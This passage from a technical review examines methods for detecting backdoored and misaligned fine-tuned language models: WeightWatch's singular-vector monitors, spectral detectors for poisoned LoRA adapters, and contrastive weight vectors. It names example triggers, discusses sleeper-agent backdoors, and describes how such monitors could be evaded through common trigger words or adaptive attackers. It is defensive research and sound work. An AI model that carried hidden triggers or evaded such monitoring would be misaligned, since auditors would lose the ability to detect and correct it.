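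The two studies don't contradict each other. An SAE can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations well with a different set of active latents, and model diffing looks for latents that change. Neither study measured how much of δ the frozen SAE captures, which is more relevant here. An SAE that explains 90% of the variance in each model's activations could still miss most of δ if δ makes up only 1% of that variance. Researchers could measure this by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction of one model's activations from its reconstruction of the other's and comparing the result with δ.

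### Chat tuning and triggered backdoors

The pretrained model's dictionary may miss too much of what chat tuning changes. Dumas and colleagues applied an SAE for the pretrained Gemma 2 2B to the chat model and used latent scaling to find chat-specific latents, but they could not interpret them. A diff-SAE on the same models gave highly interpretable latents, so the activations did contain the information.

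Dumas and colleagues offer several possible reasons why their attempt failed. The change from a pretrained model to a chat model may be too large, whereas OpenAI compared two chat models separated by a short, narrow fine-tune. Template tokens may also interfere, which seems plausible because many of chat tuning's effects appear at those tokens. Their SAE may have been too small or undertrained. OpenAI also kept only latents that caused a particular behaviour, and this filter may be essential. The results from the open-weight models support this explanation, since most of the latents that changed there had no obvious connection to misalignment either. Dumas and colleagues mention their attempt only briefly and give no scores, so it shows that the method can fail on broad fine-tuning, but not why.

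Training a new dictionary avoids the problem of missing directions but gives up the work saved by reusing an existing one. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, for example, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) predicted side effects of fine-tuning by training a separate crosscoder for each case.

None of these studies tests a fixed dictionary on a triggered backdoor. Without the trigger in its prompts, the method would depend on a leak, as ADL does. Even with the trigger, it might miss the mechanism. In the stage-wise experiments, the latents for the sleeper agent's decisions turned by more than 45 degrees while the SAE adapted, so their old directions matched poorly with what the model had learned. The resulting behaviour may be easier to find, because a pretrained model has probably seen plenty of insecure code and hateful text. Researchers could test this easily by planting a backdoor in a model that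 has a public SAE, ranking the latents with and without the trigger, and repeating the ranking on a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

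## Singular vectors of the weight difference

All the methods so far depend on the text that the models process, but the weight difference ΔW does not. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses ΔW in a method called WeightWatch, which finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the layers' outputs. The method then monitors for inputs that push the model's activations unusually far along one of these directions.

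On most of the backdoored models tested, WeightWatch flagged nearly every use of a trigger and less than 1% of ordinary chats, without needing any examples of the trigger. But it detects a trigger only when someone uses it, so it doesn't by itself reveal unknown triggers before a model is released.

### Forty directions per layer

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into a sum of simple parts:

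ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢ·uᵢ·vᵢᵀ

The uᵢ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the vᵢ. The singular values σᵢ say how large each part is, in descending order. Multiplying by an incoming activation a gives

ΔW·a = Σᵢ σᵢ·(vᵢ·a)·uᵢ

Each part takes the component of the vector a along vᵢ and adds a proportional amount of uᵢ to the output. The matrix in the toy calculation was a sum of two such products, one for the constant shift and one for the trigger.

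Zhong and Raghunathan give a simple argument for why a learned behaviour might appear as one of these parts. Suppose training repeatedly corrects a layer's output on a single input a. Each step of gradient descent changes the matrix by −η·g·aᵀ, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. After T steps,

ΔW = −η·(g₁ + … + g_T)·aᵀ

This is a single part, no matter how many training steps there were. Real training uses many inputs, and *a* changes as earlier layers learn. But if thousands of examples contain the same trigger and require the same change, their corrections should add up to a few large parts.

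In each layer, the researchers decompose the matrix that writes the attention block's output into the residual stream and the matrix that does the same for the MLP. They keep the uᵢ for the 20 largest singular values of each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer, and call these behavioural vectors.

As in the toy calculation, a trigger that is rare in ordinary text can still have a prominent direction. But a backdoor learned from only a few examples might have a small σᵢ and fall outside the top 20, and each matrix can have up to 4,096 parts after full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B. The method also misses changes elsewhere in the layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues, who analyse the same matrices, note that fine-tuning only the matrices that read from the residual stream would leave no changes for their method to find. LoRA training that adapts only attention's query and value matrices would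 be an example.

### The normal range and its false alarms

Finding the directions takes no text, but using them for monitoring does. Zhong and Raghunathan ran the fine-tuned model on a mixture of two chat collections, WildChat and UltraChat, to simulate ordinary traffic. At every token, they measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activation after that layer:

cos(a, uᵢ) = (a·uᵢ)/‖a‖

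WeightWatch records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If any token in a later input falls outside a direction's range by more than 0.01, WeightWatch flags the input and widens the range to include the new value. A second use of the same trigger might therefore go unnoticed, so an operator has to act on the first alarm. The operator can reject the input or steer the model by removing the activation's component along the direction that was out of range.

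The number of false alarms should fall as the monitor sees more traffic. Consider one direction and n inputs drawn independently from the same source. Each input is equally likely to have the highest similarity, so the chance that the newest one exceeds all the others is 1/n. The same is true of the lowest, which makes 2/n in total. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm on at least one of them is at most about

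2t/n

A model with 32 layers has t = 32 · 40 = 1,280 directions. After 100,000 inputs, the bound is 2,560/100,000, or about 2.6%.

The implementation leaves out the last three layers for numerical stability and keeps separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens, which makes 2,320 ranges for a 32-layer model. Of the 50,000 conversations in the backdoor tests, the researchers used the first 45,000 to set the ranges and the last 5,000 to measure false alarms. This would put the bound at about 10%, but the measured rates for individual models were 0.2% to 1%. The bound is for the worst case, in which no two directions raise a false alarm on the same input. An unusual input probably falls outside many ranges at once, which makes the real rate much lower. The margin of 0.01 also prevents some alarms.

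The argument doesn't account for changes in the traffic. If a service gains users who write about new subjects or in a new language, harmless inputs could set off many alarms. And as with Kumar's diff-SAE, even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when triggers are rare. If the rate is 0.5% and one conversation in 10,000 contains a trigger, false alarms would outnumber real ones by 50 to one.

### Nine kinds of backdoored model

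The backdoored models all behave in roughly the same way, refusing harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. The LoRA models come from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark, and five more come from a competition whose organisers poisoned the human feedback used for reinforcement learning. Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves. All the models are versions of Llama 2 7B.

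| Training | Type of trigger | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False alarms, chats | False alarms, MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA | badnet: "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | ctba: "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | mtba: any one of those three | 27.27% | 66.67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | sleeper: "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
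| LoRA | vpi: "Discussing OpenAI" | 96.97% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | badnet: one invented word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| Full fine-tuning | ctba: two invented words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| Full fine-tuning | mtba: either of two invented words | 93.06% | 93.33% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| RL | One phrase or string per model | 99.74% | 99.81% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

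The prompts column counts alarms raised before the model starts to answer, and the completions column counts those raised by the end of the answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The paper reports that 93% to 100% of completions were flagged across the nine setups, but its table also includes a rate of 66.67%.

The "sleeper" model uses the same trigger as the code vulnerability sleeper agent, but its hidden behaviour is to comply with harmful requests, not to write insecure code. The researchers also tried to make a fully fine-tuned version, but gave up because "2024", which is common in the calibration chats, was enough on its own to trigger the hidden behaviour. The table therefore leaves out a case that would probably have been difficult.

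An earlier version of the paper reported much worse results for full fine-tuning, with average detection rates for completions of about 99% for badnet, 56% for ctba and 73% for mtba. The researchers had trained those models on BackdoorLLM's small and inconsistent dataset, which made the models write incoherent text. After they created new data and retrained the models, detection rose to the figures in the table. The earlier results evidently understated how well the method can work.

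Each figure for full fine-tuning is an average over three models, with five checkpoints saved during the training of each. The backdoors became fully effective at around step 250. For mtba, all of WeightWatch's misses came from checkpoints at step 100 or 200. For badnet and ctba, it already flagged every completion at step 100. WeightWatch apparently detects a change in how the model treats the trigger before the trigger reliably produces the bad behaviour.

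The training made these backdoors very prominent. In the fully fine-tuned models, half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger. The researchers didn't test how detection changes when a smaller share of examples contains it, and a less prominent backdoor might not appear among the top 20 directions.

They also report no control model that saw the trigger in training but learned to answer normally, so some of the signal may come from the model having seen the odd string before. It would also help to know how often the full monitor flags harmful requests without the trigger, because the triggered test prompts were harmful requests, while the false alarm rates come from ordinary chats and MMLU questions, most of which are harmless.

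### When ordinary chats contain the trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that WeightWatch did poorly on the LoRA mtba model because "2024" and "OpenAI" often appear in the calibration chats. In this model, either word activates the backdoor by itself. Ordinary conversations containing them would widen the normal range to include the model's reaction to the trigger, so a later attack would look normal.

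The other LoRA models fit this explanation. The ctba model has the same three words but reacts only when all of them are present, which hardly ever happens in ordinary chats. WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt for this model. It seems to matter whether the calibration text triggers the learned reaction, not whether it contains the individual words.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained another LoRA mtba model with "BadMagic", "DeadSecret" and "RichDuck" as the triggers. The share of prompts that WeightWatch flagged rose from 27.27% to 52.53%, but the share of completions rose only from 66.67% to 69.70%. All these percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, so the improvement on completions would be three more detections, which could easily be chance. The researchers call the new result much better, but WeightWatch still missed almost a third of the attacks, even with triggers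 that ordinary users would almost never type.

Common words are therefore probably only part of the problem. The new model was somewhat incoherent because it used the old dataset, and the researchers had to guess one of the original training settings. Either could have affected detection. Having several alternative triggers doesn't seem to rule out detection, since detection was perfect for the later checkpoints of the fully fine-tuned mtba models.

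### Comparisons using activations

The researchers tested whether looking for unusual activations directly would work just as well, using one of the competition's RL-poisoned models. They took 313 harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 write a harmless counterpart to each, with similar wording. They then recorded the residual stream at the first token of the answer and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most.

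The first two components separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the data included triggered versions of all 313 harmful requests, but not when it included only ten. The reason is similar to the problem with averages. If two groups are a distance D apart and a share p of the prompts belongs to one of them, their separation adds p(1 − p)·D² to the variance. This is 0.22·D² with 313 triggered prompts out of 939, and about 0.015·D², or 14 times less, with ten out of 636. Other differences between the prompts can then easily dominate the first components.

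Probes based on pairs of contrasting sentences, similar to the yes-and-no probe that worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents, also failed to isolate the trigger perfectly, though they separated harmful requests from harmless ones much better. One WeightWatch direction, the twelfth from the attention matrix in layer 4, cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. ΔW therefore contains a useful direction, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which one it is, so WeightWatch monitors all of its directions.

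Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in activations, as evidence that activation methods perform poorly on rare cases. PCA's F1 score there dropped from 0.695 to 0.038 when positive examples went from half of the data to 1%. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because F1 falls as positives become rarer even if the detector stays equally good. A detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 30% of negatives has an F1 of 0.70 on balanced data and about 0.04 when positives make up 1%.

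A more direct baseline is the length of the activation difference. The researchers ran both models on each prompt, subtracted their middle-layer activations just before the answer, and flagged a prompt if the difference was longer than for 98% of 5,000 ordinary prompts. The table compares this with WeightWatch on the five RL-poisoned models:

| Model | WeightWatch, with trigger | Length of difference, with trigger | Length of difference, harmful without trigger |
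| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 98.72% | 97.44% | 38.98% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.49% | 84.66% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.50% | 71.57% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.76% | 73.48% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.81% | 69.65% |

In three of the five models, the baseline flagged harmful requests more often without the trigger than with it. The comparison starts from the pretrained Llama 2, so the difference includes everything the model learned about refusing as well as the backdoor. Both make the difference longer, so length alone doesn't distinguish them. WeightWatch can separate them because they affect different directions, and it found the backdoors despite the refusal training.

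The comparison is somewhat uneven because WeightWatch examined every token at nearly every layer, while the baseline used one token at one layer. The researchers restricted the baseline because some tokens have such large activations that they would dominate the lengths. Still, a baseline that monitored many directions of the activation difference would be a fairer test of whether the weights themselves are essential.

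WeightWatch also did much better than BEAT, a method that needs no access to a model's internals. BEAT checks whether adding a suspicious text to a harmful request stops the model from refusing. At a 2% false alarm rate, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of the attacks. Some harmless text also stops the model from refusing, just as a trigger does. For example, an instruction to summarise the passage above makes the model write a harmless summary of the harmful request.

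Detection was less reliable when the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights without first subtracting the starting model's weights. They still detected every attack on two of the five models, but only 7% of completions on another, with about 10% false alarms. An auditor without the starting model therefore can't rely on this version.

### Catching a trigger or finding it

An auditor examining a new model wants to know whether it has a backdoor and, if possible, what the trigger is. WeightWatch can't answer either question from the directions alone, because the method doesn't show what a direction means. To interpret a direction, the researchers look at the conversations with the lowest and highest similarity to it. If no conversation in the set contains the trigger, these extremes won't show the backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) also notes this limitation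 and looks for the trigger in the weights themselves.

The monitor works best if the calibration text contains no trigger, since even one example could widen the range treated as normal, but an audit needs text with at least one. Running the method on real traffic could therefore uncover a backdoor after someone has used it, and the first alarm would give the operator an example of the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead decode the same singular vectors into tokens, which requires no traffic.

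Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that someone who knows about the method could evade it. They also found that the directions can help undo a model's safeguards, so publishing the method carries some risk.

### Unlearned topics

To see whether WeightWatch also detects changes broader than a trigger, ones that affect a whole subject, the researchers tested three models that other groups had trained to "unlearn" something. One had unlearned Harry Potter, one hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security, and one harmful content more generally. The researchers removed conversations about the unlearned topic from UltraChat, used the roughly 30,000 that remained to set the normal ranges, and then asked the model about the topic.

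| Unlearned topic | Prompts flagged | Completions flagged | False alarms, chats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry Potter | 86.00% | 91.00% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and computer security | 34.17% | 36.21% | 0.74% |
| Harmful content | 89.17% | 95.42% | 0.90% |

The directions respond to subjects as well as to fixed strings, though how well they do so varies between models. The filtering makes these results somewhat artificial, because ordinary users often ask about Harry Potter, and their questions would soon make the model's unusual reaction part of the normal range.

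An audit doesn't have this problem, because common questions give the method more chances to show what changed. When the researchers ran the models on unfiltered chats and read the extreme transcripts, they found many about Harry Potter for the first model and many with nonsense answers for the other two. "Harry Potter" occurred in 1.8% of the first model's extreme transcripts and at most 0.1% of those for each of the other five models they searched, so an auditor could have discovered this change without already suspecting it.

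Steering the Harry Potter model had limited success. Without steering, it described the spider Aragog as a character from "Harry Huggins". Steering restored the title "Harry Potter", but the model then named R. L. Stine as the author and placed Aragog on an invented planet. The flagged directions evidently didn't contain the whole change.

### Auditing OLMo, Qwen and Llama

The broadest test compares the pretrained and chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran each chat model on the same million conversations. For both ends of every direction, they took ten of the thirty most extreme conversations and asked GPT-5.1 to describe what these had in common in at most ten words. They then read some of the labels, had another language model pick out surprising ones, and counted the directions whose labels contained certain keywords, out of roughly 1,000 to 1,200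 per model:

| Keyword in the label | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 16 | 61 | 67 |
| Math or formula | 15 | 23 | 64 |
| Step | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Emoji | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Politics or political | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Some of these differences also appear in the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emojis would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Qwen used the word "first" in 77% of its answers, Llama in 70% and OLMo in 30%. The researchers take use of this word as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. But they compared the chat models with one another, not with their pretrained versions, so fine-tuning may not have caused these differences. Qwen, for example, may have learned to use emojis during pretraining.

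The labels also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics, but the ten-word label described only text breaking off mid-sentence. A label would probably also omit a trigger that appears in only one or two conversations. Many of the published labels describe punctuation or word fragments, which reveal little about what fine-tuning taught the model.

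OLMo allows a further check because its fine-tuning data are public. The researchers sampled 3,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning data and from its DPO data, and a language model judged which were about each topic:

| Topic | Supervised data | DPO data | Directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 5.57% | 7.30% | 37 |
| Refusal | 1.13% | 0.47% | 16 |
| Mathematics | 7.74% | 4.84% | 15 |
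| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Poems | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Marketing | 5.77% | 3.71% | 2 |
| Emojis | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Politics | 3.74% | 1.74% | 0 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |

The data do contain Midjourney prompts, which few people would have expected, so the audit revealed something real about OLMo's training. Otherwise, the directions agree only modestly with the data. Across the nine topics, the rank correlation between a topic's share of the supervised data and its number of directions is about 0.45, which could be chance with so few topics. Midjourney prompts have three directions while Chinese ideology has none, even though both are about equally rare in the data, at three or four examples per sample.

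Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training on a topic doesn't always change behaviour. OLMo had plenty of mathematics in its fine-tuning data but solved only 8.5% of the problems on a standard school mathematics test. Their reply is reasonable, since model diffing is supposed to find what a model learned rather than what its data contained. But then a missing direction can't count against the method, so this check can confirm individual findings but can't show how much the audit missed. A better test would compare each chat model's behaviour with that of its pretrained version, on topics chosen before looking at the directions.

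## Comparing weight updates without running the model

Public repositories such as Hugging Face hold thousands of LoRA adapters, files that contain a low-rank ΔW for a well-known model. Testing every adapter on prompts would be slow, and testers wouldn't know which prompts contain a trigger. WeightWatch finds its directions in ΔW but has to run the model to use them. Other detectors compute a few statistics from ΔW and classify the adapter without running the model.

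These detectors are nearly perfect on adapters like those they were trained on, but sometimes fail badly on unfamiliar ones. They also don't show what an adapter does. Contrastive weight vectors can be used to check for a specific behaviour, but the auditor has to choose it in advance. There seems to be no published test of either approach on reinforcement learning (RL), which changes the weights differently from most supervised fine-tuning.

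### Statistics of the singular values

*Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, listed at an ICLR 2026 workshop, looks for backdoors in the singular values of ΔW. As with WeightWatch, the idea is that a few directions should dominate a backdoor's update. In the full version of the work, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, compute five statistics for each attention matrix:

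- Largest singular value: σ₁
- Size: ‖ΔW‖ = √(Σᵢ σᵢ²)
- Concentration: E = σ₁ / Σᵢ σᵢ
- Entropy: H = −Σᵢ pᵢ·log pᵢ, where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ
- Kurtosis: how much a few extreme values dominate the entries of ΔW

Here are the statistics for two made-up updates with four singular values each:

| | Update A | Update B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular values | 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Size | 7.2 | 5.5 |
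| Concentration | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 1.28 |

The entropy for A is −(0.7·ln 0.7 + 3·0.1·ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94. Four equal singular values would give the maximum, ln 4 = 1.39. A is the more concentrated update, so by this reasoning it is the more suspicious.

The table leaves out kurtosis because the singular values don't determine it. A part with a singular value of 7 could be a single entry of 7 in an otherwise zero matrix, which gives a high kurtosis, or it could be spread evenly over all the entries.

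The workshop version covers 500 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B, 400 clean and 100 poisoned. It reports 97% accuracy with less than 2% false positives. Labeling every adapter clean would be 80% accurate. If both reported figures refer to all 500 adapters, the detector made 15 errors, of which at most seven were false positives, so it missed at least eight of the 100 poisoned adapters.

The full version does better. It computes the five statistics for four attention matrices in one late layer and gives the resulting 20 numbers to a logistic regression. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of three models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B) and tested each on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters. None made an error. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the poisoned adapters' training data, compared with half for WeightWatch's fully fine-tuned models.

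The test conditions were close to the training conditions, though. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers ("cf" and "Important update:") and the same range of poisoning rates as the poisoned training adapters. The paper lists the ordinary tasks used for the clean adapters but not those used for the poisoned ones. If the tasks also differed, the detector may have partly learned to distinguish tasks. Zero false alarms on 50 clean adapters is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

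It's also unclear which statistic reveals backdoors in general. In the three-model study, size was the least informative, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for concentration. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple size statistics perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Which statistic works probably depends on how the researchers trained their adapters.

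High concentration can also have harmless causes. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned two small models on several kinds of text and found that the most concentrated updates came from Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the top direction accounted for 9.0% of the squared size of this update, compared with 4.2% for ordinary instruction data. These were full fine-tunes, so they don't directly test the adapter detectors. But they suggest that a harmless adapter trained on unusual text might look poisoned.

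### Attacks and adapters the detector hasn't seen

A practical detector has to work on attacks that were not in its training data. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for such attacks and tests it on PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters released with an earlier detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024).

Z-PEFT computes the singular values separately for every attention head in every layer, for the query update, the value update and their sum. It describes each set with 16 numbers, including the eight largest singular values and measures like those above. For Llama 2 7B, this comes to about 49,000 numbers per adapter instead of 20, which again go into a logistic regression.

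The researchers then left out one attack or type of adapter at a time and tested the detector on it:

| What was new to the detector | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (unseen adapters from known settings) | 0.999 |
| One of four attacks on a news classification task, after training on the other three | 0.910–0.989 |
| One of the same four attacks, after training on a more varied collection | 0.878–0.998 |
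| A different attack, "Alpaca", after training on the varied collection | 0.635 |
| The rank of the adapter | 0.960–1.000 |
| The adapter method: LoRA, QLoRA, DoRA or LoRA+ | 0.992–1.000 |
| The adapter method: AdaLoRA | 0.263 |

The detector transfers well between similar attacks and close relatives of LoRA, but on the Alpaca attack it is only somewhat better than chance. On AdaLoRA it did worse than chance, usually giving clean adapters higher suspicion scores than poisoned ones. It separated them perfectly when its training included AdaLoRA examples, so the weights do contain a signal that the detector hadn't learned from other adapters. AdaLoRA adjusts the rank of each matrix during training, which may be why its singular values look different. An auditor with a new kind of adapter wouldn't know in advance which of these results to expect.

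More varied training data didn't always improve the detector. On one attack at rank 256, it had an AUROC of 0.9999 after training only on the same attack at other ranks, but 0.887 after training on the varied collection.

Pitzalis and colleagues also tested the earlier ICLR workshop version of the spectral detector, which uses five numbers from one layer. It averaged 0.468 on unseen attacks. For three of the attacks, it scored only 0.41 to 0.64 even when trained and tested on the same attack. The newer version, which uses 20 numbers, might do better. PEFTGuard, which uses the raw weights, averaged 0.840, but the researchers limited its training to 24 hours.

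AUROC measures how well a detector ranks adapters, but using the detector in practice requires a threshold. Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold for their accuracy figures using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test, which an auditor wouldn't know. Neither they nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to imitate the statistics of clean adapters. Such an attacker could train several versions of a backdoor and publish the one with the least suspicious score. PEFTGuard's developers did test some adaptive attacks, and they describe it as robust to them.

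A positive result from any of these detectors means only that the adapter's statistics resemble those of the poisoned adapters used to train the detector. It can help an auditor decide which adapters to examine first, but it doesn't prove that an adapter has a hidden behaviour, or identify the behaviour or its trigger.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tried to read the behaviour from the weights. They translated the top singular direction of one matrix into tokens and looked among the top 20 for variants of "HACK", which belongs to the planted output. When the word was missing, they counted its rank as 21. The average rank was 4.75 at a poisoning rate of 5%, 9.59 at 3%, and 20.35 at 1%, so at the lowest rate the word was almost always missing. The detector still classified all the test adapters correctly. Statistics can therefore reveal a backdoor even when its content isn't readable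 from the top direction. Where the content was readable, the researchers already knew which word to look for.

### Contrastive weight vectors

An auditor who is worried about a particular behaviour, such as flattery, can create a direction in weight space that represents it. The first step is to have a model answer simple questions with an instruction to show the behaviour, and again with an instruction to show the opposite. One copy of the model is then fine-tuned on each set of answers, without the instructions. Subtracting the weights of the two copies gives the contrastive weight vector:

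w = θ(behaviour) − θ(opposite)

Using two copies removes much of what has nothing to do with the behaviour. Both copies learn the same topics and answer format, which changes the weights by roughly the same amount s. If the behaviour itself changes them by b and its opposite by −b, then

w = (θ + s + b) − (θ + s − b) = 2b

Real training won't be this symmetrical, but the shared part should still mostly cancel. To check another fine-tune of the same model, the auditor computes the cosine similarity between that fine-tune's weight difference τ and w, which measures how closely the two directions match.

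A cosine of 0.1 means only 1% of the squared length of τ lies along w. That can still be a strong signal, since two random directions in a space of a million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.001. But the weight updates from two fine-tunes of the same model aren't random directions, so the auditor should compare the result with the cosines for harmless fine-tunes.

The paper that proposed this method tested it on emergent misalignment. It made "evil" vectors, either from answers to personality questions or from other misaligned fine-tunes, and compared them with the updates from datasets that cause misalignment and from control datasets. With a few exceptions, cosine similarity correctly identified the updates from the misalignment datasets. This didn't require finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave. The method worked better with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

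This comparison used the weights from before and after each training run. A developer could compute the same cosine at every checkpoint. The results suggest that it might rise as a bad trait develops, but they are weaker evidence about how early it would rise. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number would be enough to act on.

Editing a model's weights with the vectors gives better evidence that they represent the behaviour. Adding a sycophancy vector made the model's answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it made them less so. On questions unlike the training data, these edits often worked better than steering the activations, especially for changing what an answer claimed as well as its tone.

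The main limitation is that the auditor has to know which behaviour to look for. Nobody would think to train a contrastive pair for mentioning whales after a particular tag. Even if the auditor picks the right behaviour, a backdoor might be hard to find this way, because the vector comes from ordinary questions and may have little in common with the weight changes behind a triggered behaviour. This seems to be untested.

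### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

Whether any of these tools suit RL depends partly on how RL changes the weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compares public checkpoints from before and after RL, which it defines broadly to include methods such as DPO. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. Yet in the four models for which the paper reports rank, the RL updates had on average 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

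Sparsity and low rank are different properties. A 4,096 by 4,096 update with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere changes one weight in 4,096, but it has full rank, and all its singular values are equal. An update filled with ones changes every weight but has rank 1. An RL update can therefore leave most weights unchanged and still affect a layer's output in thousands of independent directions.

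The sparsity seems to come more from training on text the model was already likely to write than from RL itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. In two models trained with DPO on unfamiliar text, only about 7% did.

Rounding accounts for much of the rest. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about three significant decimal digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) finds that the gradients in RL are dense, but the format can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, rounding erases any change below roughly 0.00008. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) finds strong sparsity in a 30-billion-parameter model in bfloat16, but only weak sparsity in a 32-bit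 format.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured the sparsity with a test designed for bfloat16. They found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate to make the changes larger, but they argue that rounding alone can't explain the pattern. Five RL runs from the same starting model, with different data and algorithms, changed many of the same weights. The overlap between runs was about 0.58, where 1 is complete overlap and about 0.43 is expected by chance. When they scrambled the internal geometry of a layer without changing what the model computed, the overlap in that layer fell to chance level. The starting model apparently helps determine where RL makes its visible changes.

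If rounding removed a change, the released model doesn't contain that change either, so an auditor of that model misses nothing. But rounding can also add noise to the changes that remain, which could obscure the weaker singular directions.

Zhu and colleagues found that RL updates also tend to fall outside the weights that contribute most to the starting model's largest singular directions. RL hardly changes the largest singular values and directions of the full weight matrices, whereas supervised fine-tuning changes them much more. The pattern also appeared in models trained as agents or on human preferences. An auditor who examines only the fine-tuned weights would probably see little sign of RL, so subtracting the starting weights first, as WeightWatch normally does, should be especially important.

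### Whether a few singular directions are enough

A method that keeps only a few directions could miss most of a nearly full-rank update. If all 4,096 singular values of a matrix's update were equal, the 20 directions that WeightWatch keeps would account for only 0.5% of the update's squared size, and the choice of those 20 would be arbitrary.

Real updates aren't that flat. Altaf points out that rank measures mean little without a comparison with random noise. In one supervised fine-tune, 97.3% of the singular values were at least 1% as large as the biggest, compared with 99.6% for random noise. Stable rank, Σᵢ σᵢ²/σ₁², gives more weight to the strongest directions, and by this measure the update was 4.5 times as concentrated as noise. The update looks close to full rank by the first measure and concentrated by the second because it has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.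 Altaf found the same general shape in thirteen pairs of released models, including the RL stage of OLMo 2 1B, where rounding may account for many of the directions that a simple count includes.

The shape of an update doesn't show what the model learned, though. In Altaf's experiments, DPO produced updates with nearly the same shape from real preference labels as from labels with a random half swapped, which contain no information about preferences.

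Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that the strongest directions matter in RL. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, they kept only the top singular direction of each update, enlarged it to the size of the full update, and added it to the starting model. The resulting model reached an average of 99% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. Supervised fine-tuning needed many more directions. The 99% is a ratio of accuracies, so it somewhat overstates how much of the improvement was recovered. For example, if training raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, a reduced model scoring 79.2% would have 99% of the trained model's accuracy but 97% of the gain.

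Other effects of training may depend on the weaker directions. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) made the same reduction in five models and tested them on other abilities. In the four trained only with RL, scores on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, fell by 3.8 to 4.5 points. General knowledge also declined in all four, and instruction-following declined in three. The fifth model, which also had supervised training, improved on both safety and knowledge. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve abilities other than reasoning.

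The enlargement makes the lower scores hard to interpret. If the top direction holds 4% of an update's squared size, it has to be multiplied by five to match the full update's size. The lower scores could come from exaggerating the top direction instead of from losing the others. Keeping the top direction at its original strength would help separate these explanations.

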